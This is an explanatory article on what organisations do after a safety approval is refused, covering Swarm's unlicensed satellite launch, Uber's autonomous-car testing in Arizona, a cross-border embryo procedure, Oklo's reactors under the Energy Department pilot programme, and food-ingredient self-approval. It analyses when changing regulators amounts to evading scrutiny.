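# What organisations do after a safety approval is refused: shifting to less-supervised routes

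## What a refused safety approval is and what counts as shifting

Many activities that could hurt bystanders need somebody's approval before they begin. Regulators license rocket launches and nuclear reactors, ethics boards clear drug trials, and committees inside some AI companies sign off on new models before public release. If the reviewers refuse, the applicant can fix the problem, argue, give up or go ahead regardless. It can also shift to a less-supervised route, which means carrying on with much the same activity under different arrangements, where fewer people examine the danger behind the refusal or the same number examine it less closely.

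Shifts are easy to confuse with plain rule-breaking, shopping around for a lenient regulator, and never having asked for approval. The case of one small satellite company, which was refused approval and flew its satellites anyway, helps distinguish them, partly because it is not quite a shift itself.

### Swarm Technologies and its four satellites

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to relay short messages from sensors in remote places through a network of very small satellites. On 26 April 2017 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use in the United States, for an experimental licence to fly four prototypes called SpaceBEEs. A satellite that communicates with American ground stations needs an FCC licence. Wagner (2018) explains in *BEEs in Space*, a legal paper on the case, that the FCC may grant one only if it finds that the grant serves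 the public interest. FCC staff consider the risk of collisions in orbit when they assess this.

Each SpaceBEE measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres, about a quarter of a CubeSat, the 10-centimetre cube that builders of small satellites use as a standard unit. The US military tracks objects in orbit with a set of sensors called the Space Surveillance Network, and satellite operators rely on its data to avoid collisions. Small objects are harder to track. Swarm proposed two remedies in its debris assessment, a revised version of which it later filed with Swarm Technologies' *Narrative Exhibit & Table of Contents* (2018). Reflectors on the narrow faces would return radar signals in the Ku band, a range of high radio frequencies, and make each narrow face appear ten times its real area to a suitable radar. Each satellite would also report its GPS position when a ground station requested it.

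During the summer, FCC staff asked about the size of the antennas, how the satellites would behave if they tumbled, and whether the Haystack radar in Massachusetts, for which the reflectors were designed, would need special funding to observe the satellites. Scheffler (2017), in *Request for Info*, answered for Swarm that it would not, because such observations were part of Haystack's normal work.

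On 12 December 2017 Anthony Serafini, who headed the FCC's experimental licensing branch, wrote that the FCC could not grant the application. Parts of his letter appear in ARRL's *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*, a news item from the American amateur-radio association. The satellites fell below the size at which the network detects objects as a matter of routine, and the reflectors would help only with the small part of the network that works in the Ku band. If a SpaceBEE came close to a working spacecraft, the ability of that spacecraft's operators to plan an avoidance manoeuvre would be "reduced or eliminated". Serafini dismissed the application without prejudice, which left Swarm free to apply again. (The letter's date varies between accounts, and some put it at 17 December. The FCC itself later placed the launch one month after the denial,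 which fits the 12th.)

By then Swarm had already arranged a launch through Spaceflight, a Seattle company that books spare room on other people's rockets. Spaceflight had bought places from Antrix, the commercial arm of the Indian space agency. Swarm was due to deliver the satellites to Spaceflight a month before launch, so the handover and the refusal probably fell within days of each other. The rocket left India on 12 January 2018 with all four SpaceBEEs aboard. Spaceflight said afterwards, according to GeekWire, that it had not known of the refusal. The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) reprints a remark by Spaceflight's president, Curt Blake, that he had always assumed nobody would launch without the approvals. For more than a week, SpaceNews reported, Swarm also exchanged signals with the satellites through ground stations in the state of Georgia without a licence.

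The FCC found out within two months, and Swarm admitted it only then. On 7 March, Serafini (2018), in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, told the company that the FCC was suspending another approval while it considered whether Swarm was fit to hold a licence. That approval covered larger satellites of the standard CubeSat size, due to fly in April on a rocket from the launch company Rocket Lab. Swarm had obtained it less than three months after the refusal, so a lawful way into orbit was open and not very slow. Spangelo later more or less conceded this in an interview, Nextgov's *Launching Rogue Satellites Into Space Was a ‘Mistake’* (2018).

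The Commission announced a settlement on 20 December 2018. In the FCC order that closed the case, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted that it had acted unlawfully, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. For three years it had to notify the FCC before each launch. If it lacked approval at any stage of the preparations, it had to tell its launch companies and withdraw its satellites. The commissioners decided not to hold a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold licences, and avoiding that hearing probably mattered more to a satellite company than the fine.

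Analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018) read the FCC's penalty against Swarm as a message to other small-satellite firms that they had to follow the rules. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly, who voted for the penalty, was less sure. His *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* called the sum "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior", and he hoped the bad press would deter firms instead. His colleagues had already rejected a lower figure that FCC staff had negotiated with Swarm. That same year, the FCC had imposed a $120 million fine over robocalls from disguised numbers. Whether a firm gains by evading a refusal also depends on the odds of detection and what it would lose by waiting, but O'Rielly had a fair point about the size of the fine.

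Swarm, meanwhile, had returned to authorised launches. In September 2018, while its investigation was still open, the FCC approved three redesigned SpaceBEEs of standard size. They launched on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 3 December, 17 days before the settlement became public. Swarm later held a 15-year licence for a whole constellation, with a term starting in September 2020 (FCC, 2020).

The danger behind the refusal also looks smaller in hindsight. Swarm told the FCC in June 2018 that the military had tracked the first four satellites without gaps. That is the company's own claim, but the head of LeoLabs, a private tracking firm, said his company had been tracking them automatically before anyone there knew they were special. This doesn't make the refusal a mistake, because FCC staff had to decide based on what they could know in December 2017, and the reassuring data came from the flight they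 had refused.

### Gate, refusal, route and supervision

A safety gate is a point at which someone with the power to refuse must approve an activity as safe before it goes ahead. Serafini's branch operated one. Spaceflight could in practice have kept the satellites off the rocket, but it was not a gate because it did not require them to have a licence. It has since moved towards becoming one. Blake told a conference in June 2018 that no unlicensed satellite would go onto the launch vehicle.

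A refusal is a decision at a gate not to approve, whatever its formal label. Serafini dismissed Swarm's application and the FCC later called this a denial, but either way Swarm had no permission. Withdrawal of an earlier approval also counts. Swarm had permission to fly its larger satellites on 6 March 2018 and had lost it by the next day, though this time the objection was to the company's conduct rather than the design. This counts even though Serafini described the file as "pending", because Swarm had lost an approval and was not waiting for a first answer. An application still under review has not been refused, however long the wait, because nobody has yet decided against it.

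A route is the set of approvals, rules and overseers under which someone carries out an activity. The route Swarm planned in 2017 involved an FCC licence, a broker in Seattle and a launch by an Indian state agency.

Routes differ in their supervision: who decides, on what evidence, whether before or after the act, who hears about it, and what follows a breach. At the FCC, a specialist branch decided beforehand, based on a debris assessment and months of questions. Once Swarm ignored the refusal, supervision of the collision risk depended on whether anyone in Washington would notice afterwards and what the penalty would be. International law does not clearly provide the missing supervision. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to authorise and continuously supervise private activities in space. Wagner leaves open whether India should therefore have checked for an American licence,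 and whether the United States should have made sure, after its refusal, that Swarm's satellites stayed on the ground.

### What an applicant can do after a refusal

| Response | What the applicant does | Who examines the refused risk next |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and reapply | Changes the activity to meet the objection, and asks again | Reviewers at the same gate, on new evidence |
| Appeal | Asks someone with authority over the gate to overturn the decision | A higher reviewer |
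| Abandon | Drops the activity | Nobody needs to |
| Defy | Goes ahead without the approval and with nothing in its place | Nobody, until somebody finds out |
| Shift | Carries on with substantially the same activity under other approvals or rules | Fewer people, or people who look less closely |

Organisations mix these responses. Swarm defied the FCC in January 2018 and by early March had approval for a corrected design. It could also have appealed, since FCC rules let an applicant ask the full Commission to review a staff decision.

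Repair and appeal keep the refused risk under review by someone who can refuse it again. Defiance and shifting both avoid that review. Unlike a defiant applicant, one that shifts can answer a challenge by citing a permit from another authority, an exemption, a rule that does not cover the new setting, or its own authority to decide. Many shifts are therefore lawful, but whether a lawful shift is also justified is a separate question.

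### Four conditions for a shift

An organisation has shifted if all of the following hold:

1. Someone at a safety gate refused the activity.
2. What the organisation did next was substantially the same activity.
3. It used a different route.
4. People on the new route examined the refused risk less closely.

Whether a change of route counts as shifting does not depend on motive. An organisation may change routes to avoid scrutiny, because the other route is quicker, or because its lawyers think it was the correct one from the start. Outsiders can rarely tell which, and the loss of scrutiny is the same in each case.

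An activity is substantially the same if the reasons for the refusal still apply to it. The SpaceBEEs ended up at about 500 kilometres instead of the 580 in the application, but flying them was still substantially the same activity because the FCC had objected to their size. The later 10-centimetre version met that objection, so flying it was repair.

The comparison of supervision also covers only the risk that led to the refusal, so a route with a lot of paperwork can still be the less supervised one. For example, engineers at a launch company may check a satellite closely for anything that could damage the rocket but never ask whether radar can find it after launch.

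A move to another authority also doesn't count as a shift if the officials there look just as hard. In September 2019 New Zealand authorised 12 SpaceBEEs of the same quarter size that the FCC had turned down in 2017, according to a permit summary from the country's business ministry, MBIE (2019). Although the change of country resembles a shift, the permit looks more like a fresh decision on better evidence. Applicants in New Zealand needed a debris plan that met prescribed requirements, and by then at least two systems had tracked the first four SpaceBEEs during their twenty months in orbit. This is an inference from the criteria and the dates, and it would be wrong if the officials Approved the satellites without properly checking that they could be tracked.

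Swarm's launch in January 2018 is best described as defiance rather than a shift to another route. It resembles a shift because the FCC had refused approval, the satellites were the same, and nobody examined the collision risk again before they flew. But Swarm did not turn to India because of the refusal. The satellites flew on schedule on the rocket the company had intended to use from the start, through the same broker and launch agency, and the only change was the missing approval. If going without an approval were enough to make a new route, every act of defiance would be a shift and the distinction would be useless. Swarm also had no permit or rule that let it fly, as it admitted in the settlement. The broker and the launch state made the defiance easier by not checking. The Space Review comes close to this reading, describing a deliberate choice by Swarm that was helped along by gaps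 between the various parties.

SpaceX's test flight of 9 December 2020 is a clearer case of the same thing. Before flying SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket, from Boca Chica in Texas, the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, for a waiver to exceed the permitted level of risk to the public. The FAA denied the waiver and SpaceX launched anyway. The rocket exploded on landing and injured nobody. The denied waiver was a refusal, but SpaceX launched from the same site, under the same regulator and without any alternative approval. In a statement of February 2021, the FAA said that it had made SpaceX investigate the breach and had suspended any testing at the site that could affect public safety until it had approved the company's corrective measures.

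OceanGate's submersible Titan does not count as a shift either, in this case because nobody ever refused it approval. Builders of passenger submersibles normally submit a design to a classification society, a private body whose engineers check vessels against published standards. OceanGate never submitted Titan, which imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its report of August 2025 that the company had evaded scrutiny for years, in part by exploiting allowances for scientific work and confusion about which rules applied. Specialists in the trade had warned OceanGate in 2018 about operating without certification, but they had no power to stop the dives, so their warning was not a refusal, even though Titan was a far graver matter than anything Swarm did. The distinction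 matters in practice because a shared register of refusals might catch an applicant that shifts, but it would have held no entry for Titan. Swarm provides a minor example of the same kind. The FCC's investigators found that it had run unauthorised tests with weather balloons, which In Compliance Magazine dates to 2017, before the refusal.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Lawyers and economists use the term regulatory arbitrage when someone arranges an activity to fall under lighter rules without changing its substance much. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer, in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), described it as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. In safety, it usually means choosing a lenient regulator at the outset, as when a shipowner registers a vessel in a country with lax inspections.

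Shifting can lead a company to the same regulator as arbitrage would, but it comes after a refusal, which changes what people know. A company that picks a lenient authority at the start may suspect that a stricter one would turn it down, but nobody has yet examined its plans and refused them. After a refusal, the applicant knows of a specific objection, with reasons, from people who examined the plans. Officials at the next authority can ask to see that objection and ask what has changed since. If two companies bring the same design to the same office and only one has already been refused, that one is shifting and the other is at most engaged in arbitrage.

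Swarm's use of an Indian rocket does not count as shifting to a less-supervised route. American law bound the company wherever it launched from, and it applied to the FCC as that law required. Swarm said in its filings that it chose the orbit because of the launch opportunities available.

The distinction is less clear when a refusal is expected but has not been issued. Suppose that reviewers tell an applicant informally that they will refuse approval, and the applicant withdraws its application a week before the decision and goes elsewhere. This is not a shift under the four conditions because there was no formal refusal, although the applicant knows nearly as much as a refusal letter would have told it. Counting only shifts that follow formal refusals will miss such cases and produce too low a total.

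## Taking the activity to another authority or country

An applicant that one authority has refused can often take the same activity, under the same name, to another authority with power over it. Responsibility then passes to a neighbouring state, a foreign government or a different agency of the same government. As with Swarm's permit from New Zealand, a change of authority proves little until someone compares what each authority examined.

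Three cases partly fit the pattern of taking a refused activity to another authority or country. Uber's is the closest. It moved its self-driving cars from California to Arizona, though California never ruled on whether the cars were safe. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, completed in Mexico a procedure he had begun in the United States, but he went there before he asked for American approval. Oklo, a reactor company, turned from the American nuclear regulator to the Department of Energy, but the reactor it has started up is not the one the regulator refused.

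### Uber's move from California to Arizona

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each monitored by an employee in the driver's seat. California had required a permit for such testing since 2014, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber the same day to stop until it had one. Uber declined to apply, arguing that the rules covered only cars that could drive without human supervision, which its own could not yet do. A week later, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber then trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

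California had not refused Uber a permit, because Uber had never requested one. The DMV instead refused to let the cars on public roads by withdrawing their registrations, because Uber had no permit. It had not examined the software or the operators' training and found them inadequate. The risk it refused to accept was that Uber would test on public streets without any outsider having checked its precautions, and moving to Arizona did not reduce that risk. The case therefore falls between shifting to another authority after a refusal and failing to ask for approval.

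Uber could have fixed the problem fairly easily. It did eventually apply, and in March 2017 California gave it a permit that at first covered two cars. But it built a much larger operation in Arizona, with 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe by March 2018. Those figures come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot regulate.

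The NTSB compared what the two states asked of a company that tested with an operator on board. In California the company had to train its operators, test under controlled conditions first and report crashes. It also had to file a yearly count of disengagements, the occasions on which the operator or the system itself switched the automation off. DMV staff reviewed each application and could demand more documents before they approved it. (This describes the rules as they stood in 2019, after some additions.)

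Arizona's executive order of August 2015 required that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, direct the vehicle's movement if necessary, and it set no other condition on automated driving. The state's transport department had no instructions to ask for applications. A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing with nobody in the car. Uber always had an operator on board, so it filed nothing with the state before or during its tests in Tempe.

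On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the Volvos hit and killed a 49-year-old woman at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid one within the limits Uber had set on its braking. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. This left the operator to respond, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

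The NTSB separates the probable cause of a crash from contributing factors, and does not assign legal blame. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board next faulted Uber's management for not adequately assessing the company's risks, not supervising its operators effectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that is mostly reliable. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was the safety of road tests. In September and October 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.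 In the recordings they did review between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

The last two factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

So the state's role was a factor, but it ranked well below others, and it is hard to say how much the move itself contributed. The California conditions listed by the NTSB did not include a second person in the car. Uber already gave its operators at least three weeks of training and banned phones, so an application describing these policies might well have satisfied the DMV. Uber also reduced the crew about nine months after leaving California, so an approval from the winter of 2016 would have covered the earlier, safer arrangement. That approval would have helped in 2018 only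 if the DMV had required Uber to report changes.

Pennsylvania's later guidance, which officials there told the NTSB was strongly influenced by the Tempe crash, would have come closer to addressing the problem. A company that wants to test above 25 miles per hour must either put a second operator in the front of the car or give a lone operator enhanced training. The permit is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied for one by 2019, and officials asked each of them for more information before approving its application. However, the NTSB cautioned that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer. The crash shows that a company with serious gaps in its safety management could test on Arizona's roads without anyone outside the company asking about them, but it does not show that California would have found those gaps.

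Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test, and in May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe operation. It resumed testing that December in Pittsburgh under a Pennsylvania permit, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. Arizona did not change its rules, and when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test there as Uber had. In June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on such testing.

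### Zhang's procedure in New York and Mexico

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy. They carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and mutations in those genes can cause severe disease. In the technique Zhang used, a doctor removes the chromosomes from a donor egg with healthy mitochondria and replaces them with the chromosomes from the mother's egg. A child born this way has DNA from three people, and a daughter could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

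BuzzFeed dates Zhang's first such procedure in Mexico to the summer of 2015, and the mother had a son. The embryo came from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats an embryo modified in this way as a drug and a biological product. Nobody may give such a product to patients experimentally until an application to the FDA for a clinical trial is in effect.

In a letter to Zhang dated 4 August, FDA (2017) stated that he had made the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico for implantation before he asked the agency, on 22 April 2016, for a preliminary meeting about a clinical trial. The agency declined that request. Zhang therefore cannot have exported the embryo in response to a refusal.

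The agency's reason for declining makes the case harder to classify. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA, in its annual spending acts, from using its funds to accept an application for a trial in which researchers deliberately create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. FDA staff could not have accepted Zhang's application however good his evidence was.

For Zhang this was certainly a refusal. The FDA had the power to authorise a trial and said no, so the research could not legally go ahead in the United States. It refused because Congress had already ruled out a whole class of research, not because of any objection to his particular plan, and its letter does not assess whether his technique was safe. New data could not have made the application acceptable, because only Congress could lift the bar.

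The reviewers at home had orders not to examine the risk at all, so it also makes little sense to ask whether Mexico examined it less closely. This is better described as a legislative ban than as a refused safety approval. The ban may still be justified, because legislators may have good reasons, unrelated to the risk to one patient, for stopping heritable changes. But someone who goes abroad to avoid it is not ignoring an expert finding of danger.

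British authorities did consider the technique, and approved it for severe mitochondrial disease, according to *FDA Reprimands Fertility Doctor for Marketing Genetic Modification of Human Embryos*, an article from the American advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society. They advised against offering it to otherwise healthy people with fertility problems, because nobody had established a strong causal link between infertility and faulty mitochondria. An American patient who went to Britain for treatment would therefore have met more scrutiny than at home.

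Zhang instead split the procedure between two countries. Gizmodo reported that American rules were an obstacle to implanting the embryo and Mexican rules to making it, so he made it in the United States and implanted it in Mexico. By that account, neither country's officials had the whole procedure to review. The FDA did not accept that this made his actions legal. American law allows the export of an unlicensed biological product only under certain exemptions, most of which require either a trial already in effect or a written notice or certification to the agency, and Zhang's export had met none of them.

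Zhang's conduct after April 2016 looks more like a shift. In his request he had promised that his company, Darwin Life, would not use the technique again in the United States to support procedures abroad until the FDA had authorised a trial. The agency found that he was still marketing it for mitochondrial disease and for age-related infertility, the kind of use that Britain had advised against. According to Gizmodo, the plan was again to do the laboratory work in the United States and the implantation elsewhere, for up to $100,000. The FDA's letter documents the advertising but no further transfers. In it, the agency asked Zhang to explain in writing how he would correct the violation and prevent another, but imposed no fine.

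### Oklo's reactors

Oklo's case involves two American agencies and more than one reactor, and accounts that run the reactors together get it wrong.

On 6 January 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, denied Oklo's application to build and operate a small power reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. NRC (2022) said that after almost 22 months the application still had significant gaps in its description of possible accidents and in its classification of safety systems and components, which determines how strictly a company must design and test each part. The denial was without prejudice, and the commission made no finding on whether Aurora was safe. It was still a refusal, because NRC staff had examined the plan and decided that they could not continue without the missing analysis. They also told the company what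 to supply, which the FDA did not do with Zhang.

Oklo at first chose to fix its application and reapply. It said it was eager to keep working with the NRC, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*. Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear startup Oklo returns to NRC after rare rejection* that in March 2025 Oklo was preparing a second application.

Two months later another route to approval opened. The Department of Energy (DOE) has had the power to approve its own reactors since the NRC began work in 1975, and for decades it used that power for a small number of research and military reactors on government land. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up what became the Reactor Pilot Program, which extends this power to privately built experimental reactors, including some outside the national laboratories. That August the department selected 11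 projects from ten companies, three of which belonged to Oklo.

One of the three, the Groves Isotope Test Reactor near Lockhart, Texas, first sustained a nuclear chain reaction in August 2026. Oklo (2026) called it the first reactor in the programme to do so on private land. The department had cleared it for unrestricted operation by 12 November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

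Groves is a different reactor from the Aurora, which the NRC refused in 2022. Groves sits in a pool of water, uses low-enriched uranium, and is meant to give Oklo experience for later reactors that make isotopes for medicine and research. The Aurora was a fast reactor, which sustains its reaction without slowing the neutrons down, and it was meant to generate electricity. Oklo's isotope business had applied to the NRC to build four larger reactors in Idaho, but it withdrew that application to go through the Department of Energy first, as Nuclear News' *Oklo provides updates on DOE, NRC approvals* (2026) explains. The NRC had not refused the application before the business changed route.

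Aurora itself is the better candidate for a shift, because it too is now in the pilot programme. The refused version would have produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, and the NRC now gives a maximum of 75, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026). A reactor of that size needs a new accident analysis whoever reviews it. If Oklo has now done the work that was missing in 2022, it has taken a repaired application to a different office. It has shifted to a less-supervised route only if gaps remain and the Department of Energy has let them pass. In June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis that, by Oklo's description, covers hazards, accidents and safety controls. These are the right subjects, but the NRC has not ruled on whether the analysis would meet its requirements.

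Oklo also plans to return to the NRC for a commercial operating licence after the pilot phase, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Oklo pilot reactor facilities advances*. The department's approval would then let Aurora run as a test reactor before the NRC has approved it, but would not permanently replace an NRC licence.

### How the two nuclear reviews differ

No reactor has been through both reviews in full, so the table compares the NRC's review of the first Aurora with the department's review of Groves, which has gone further than its review of the new Aurora.

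| Stage | NRC and the first Aurora, 2020–2022 | DOE and Groves, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | In March 2020 Oklo applied for one licence to build and operate; staff accepted the application in June | In January Oklo and the department signed an agreement to work together under the programme |
| Terms of the review | Staff tried to resolve gaps in the application with Oklo before setting a schedule | In March the department approved a safety design agreement, which settles the safety and regulatory framework |
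| Accident analysis | Oklo sent reports in July 2021 and supplements in October; staff found that the gaps remained | The department reviews a preliminary safety analysis, then a final one |
| Permission to start | Not reached | After a readiness review, the department authorised start-up in July |
| Result | Denied in January 2022 | Critical in August; cleared for unrestricted operation by November |

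On paper, the department's review process is reasonably solid. It includes two versions of an accident analysis and, as World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reported, a readiness review before anyone loads fuel. The department gave permission to start about six months after the agreement was signed, whereas the NRC spent 22 months without ruling on safety. But Groves is a different and simpler kind of reactor than the one the NRC reviewed, so the difference in time is weak evidence of how carefully either body looked. The standards the reviewers apply, how free they are to refuse, and who can check their work matter more.

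The department sets many of its requirements in internal orders, which it rewrote for the pilot programme in the autumn and winter of 2025. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) described more than a dozen of the new orders, which the broadcaster NPR had obtained. They were about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of roughly two-thirds. Seven security directives totalling over 500 pages had become one 23-page order. The old rules prohibited radioactive discharges into public sewers, with some exceptions, while the new ones said only that companies should avoid them. Operators no longer had to keep radiation exposure as far below the legal limit as they reasonably could, or to make one engineer responsible for each critical safety system.

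The department told NPR that it wanted to "expedite our review process while maintaining safety and security standards". Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thought the rule on keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable was worth reconsidering, because managers had often applied it too strictly. But she called the changes to environmental protection "very clearly a loosening" and thought the public should have had a chance to discuss them. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump dismissed him in 2025, doubted that the cuts would save much time. He said companies had known how to comply with explicit rules and might be less sure how to comply with vaguer ones.

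The number of pages is a crude measure of safety, and many of the deletions have no bearing on the 2022 refusal. NRC staff had objected to how Oklo analysed accidents and classified safety systems, not to its guards or its plans for waste water. Of the changes Brumfiel reported, the loss of the engineer assigned to each safety system is the most closely related to those objections. This gives some reason to think that the department now looks less closely at the risks behind the refusal, but the evidence is weaker than the figure of 750 pages makes it seem.

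The NRC is independent of the Department of Energy, but in the pilot programme the Secretary of Energy both promotes new reactors and approves them. Trump's order told him to approve at least three, with the goal of all three reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. Under such an order, a reviewer can still reject a design, but only if enough others remain to meet the target. At a meeting with the industry in June 2025, Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department, said, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier."

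Each company also has a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, whose members report directly to the secretary. Camacho noted that the current secretary, Chris Wright, used to sit on Oklo's board. About 30 of the department's experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC review the applications, and nothing published so far shows that anyone pressured them. Groves missed the July deadline by a month, so the deadline did not override everything else, although unfinished construction may explain the delay just as well as careful review does.

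**Public access.** During the first Aurora review, the NRC held public meetings, and after the denial, people the decision might affect could ask to take part in a hearing. The Department of Energy can change its orders without public notice or comment. It used to post them in a public database, but it gave the rewritten orders to the companies without publishing them, and the public learned of them from NPR in January 2026. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department had put them online by late February and told NPR so in response to a freedom-of-information request. The department described the early sharing as part of an "iterative effort", although the copies NPR had seen in January were marked "Approved" and not marked as drafts.

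The critical commentary *New Trump Nuclear Reactor Policy* says the department has also exempted what it calls advanced reactors from environmental impact statements, and invited comments only afterwards. Oklo announced the November clearance of Groves in a press release. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) reported finding no announcement on the department's website and no date for the decision. The Vanguard USA is a small outlet and may have missed something, but people living near Lockhart would have had to rely largely on the company for the news.

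In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the programme's legal basis dubious and said that the administration had created it to circumvent the NRC's stricter rules. Chimi Zacot, an acting deputy assistant secretary at the department, said in Oklo's November press release that the programme had sped up the path from design to demonstration "while upholding best-in-class safety standards". Both have a stake in the argument. Lyman's charge is aimed at the government that opened the route, and a company can use a lawful programme without having designed it. Groves had been running for about three months when the department cleared it, which is far too short a time to tell whether the review was good enough.

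How thoroughly the NRC will review Aurora when Oklo comes back matters more. The commission has agreed to restrict its later reviews of facilities that the department has authorised, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported that the commission published guidance for such applications on 23 November 2026. The guidance is optional and is meant to streamline reviews that draw on an earlier authorisation from the energy or war department. The NRC was also issuing a separate rule to create the pathway for these applications.

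A reactor that has run for a year gives reviewers evidence they can't get from drawings, and it is sensible to use it. But a year without trouble is little evidence about rare accidents, which were part of what NRC staff wanted Oklo to describe in 2022. If NRC staff review the accident analysis themselves, Oklo's time with the department will have postponed their scrutiny of a commercial Aurora. If they mostly accept the department's conclusions, only the department will have judged whether Oklo's answers to their 2022 questions were satisfactory. When the department approved Aurora's preliminary analysis in June 2026, Oklo had not said when the final one would be ready.

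## Routes on which the applicant approves itself

Oklo took its reactors to another government department, whose staff could in principle have turned it down. On self-approval routes, the applicant itself judges whether it meets the conditions for going ahead, and nobody outside the organisation can refuse it. A company can still decide carefully by employing good scientists and listening to them, but the people deciding lose time or money if the answer is no.

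An applicant can approve itself in two ways. It can place its activity in a category that needs no outside approval, as an American food company does when it concludes that experts already accept a new ingredient as safe. Or it can use an override, a built-in way to bypass a check in urgent or exceptional cases, as a nurse does when she takes a drug from a locked cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Unlike a category, which can cover a product for decades, an override covers one occasion, though the difference shrinks if people use overrides every day.

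### How a company decides that an ingredient is safe

Since 1958, American law has required companies to get FDA approval before putting a new additive in food, except for substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) for their intended use. Congress expected the exception to cover common substances such as oils and vinegar, according to *Broken GRAS*, a series of articles by Neltner and Maffini for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). EDF, an American advocacy group, sued the FDA over the exception and lost.

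A company can apply the exception to its own product. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a reform the agency proposed in 2026, describes the test. The substance must be reasonably certain to do no harm in its intended use, which is also the standard for additives. The data that establish this must be public, and qualified experts must generally accept that the use is safe. To decide whether the substance passes, the company can rely on its own staff, consultants or a panel of experts that it pays. Once it has concluded that the substance passes, it can start selling. It may send the FDA a notice with its reasons but does not have to.

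In one respect this test is harder to pass than the one for additives, because a company cannot base its case on confidential data. But if it sends no notice, nobody outside the company checks whether it has met the test. In a letter to the agency, EDF (2025) complained that companies often announce their conclusions in press releases but keep the safety assessments private. If so, they fail the test by definition, because experts cannot generally recognise the safety of something they have not been able to examine.

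Nobody knows how many such ingredients there are. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the industry, estimated that companies had cleared about 1,000 substances for human food without telling the FDA. The agency's economists use that figure as a lower bound for human and animal food together, and assume an upper bound of 3,000.

### Apoaequorin

Quincy Bioscience, an American company, sells apoaequorin, a protein first found in jellyfish, as a memory supplement called Prevagen. A company that wants to use a supplement ingredient introduced since 1994 must usually notify the FDA at least 75 days before it starts selling. The agency then makes a formal assessment and publishes it, even if the company withdraws its notice.

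The FDA objected to Quincy's notices in 2008 and 2012, partly for safety reasons. A year after the second objection, the company began selling NeuroShake, a protein shake containing apoaequorin, as ordinary food. Neltner and Maffini write that it "presumably" did so based on its own conclusion that apoaequorin was GRAS in dairy products.

The shake was also useful to the supplement business. If an ingredient is already in the ordinary food supply, a company can put it in a supplement at a similar dose without the special notice. Robert Durkin, who had worked on supplements at the FDA, told Wired that once apoaequorin entered the food supply this way, the agency's original argument that it was not a dietary ingredient "goes away". That argument concerned legal classification, however, and selling a shake did not answer the safety objections.

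In late 2014 Quincy sent the FDA a notice about the use of apoaequorin in food. The notice disclosed more than 2,200 reports of ill effects from people who had taken the supplement, including headaches, dizziness, high blood pressure and memory problems. Quincy classed 26 as serious. Two physicians hired by the law firm that filed the notice for Quincy reviewed the serious cases and concluded that apoaequorin was probably not the cause.

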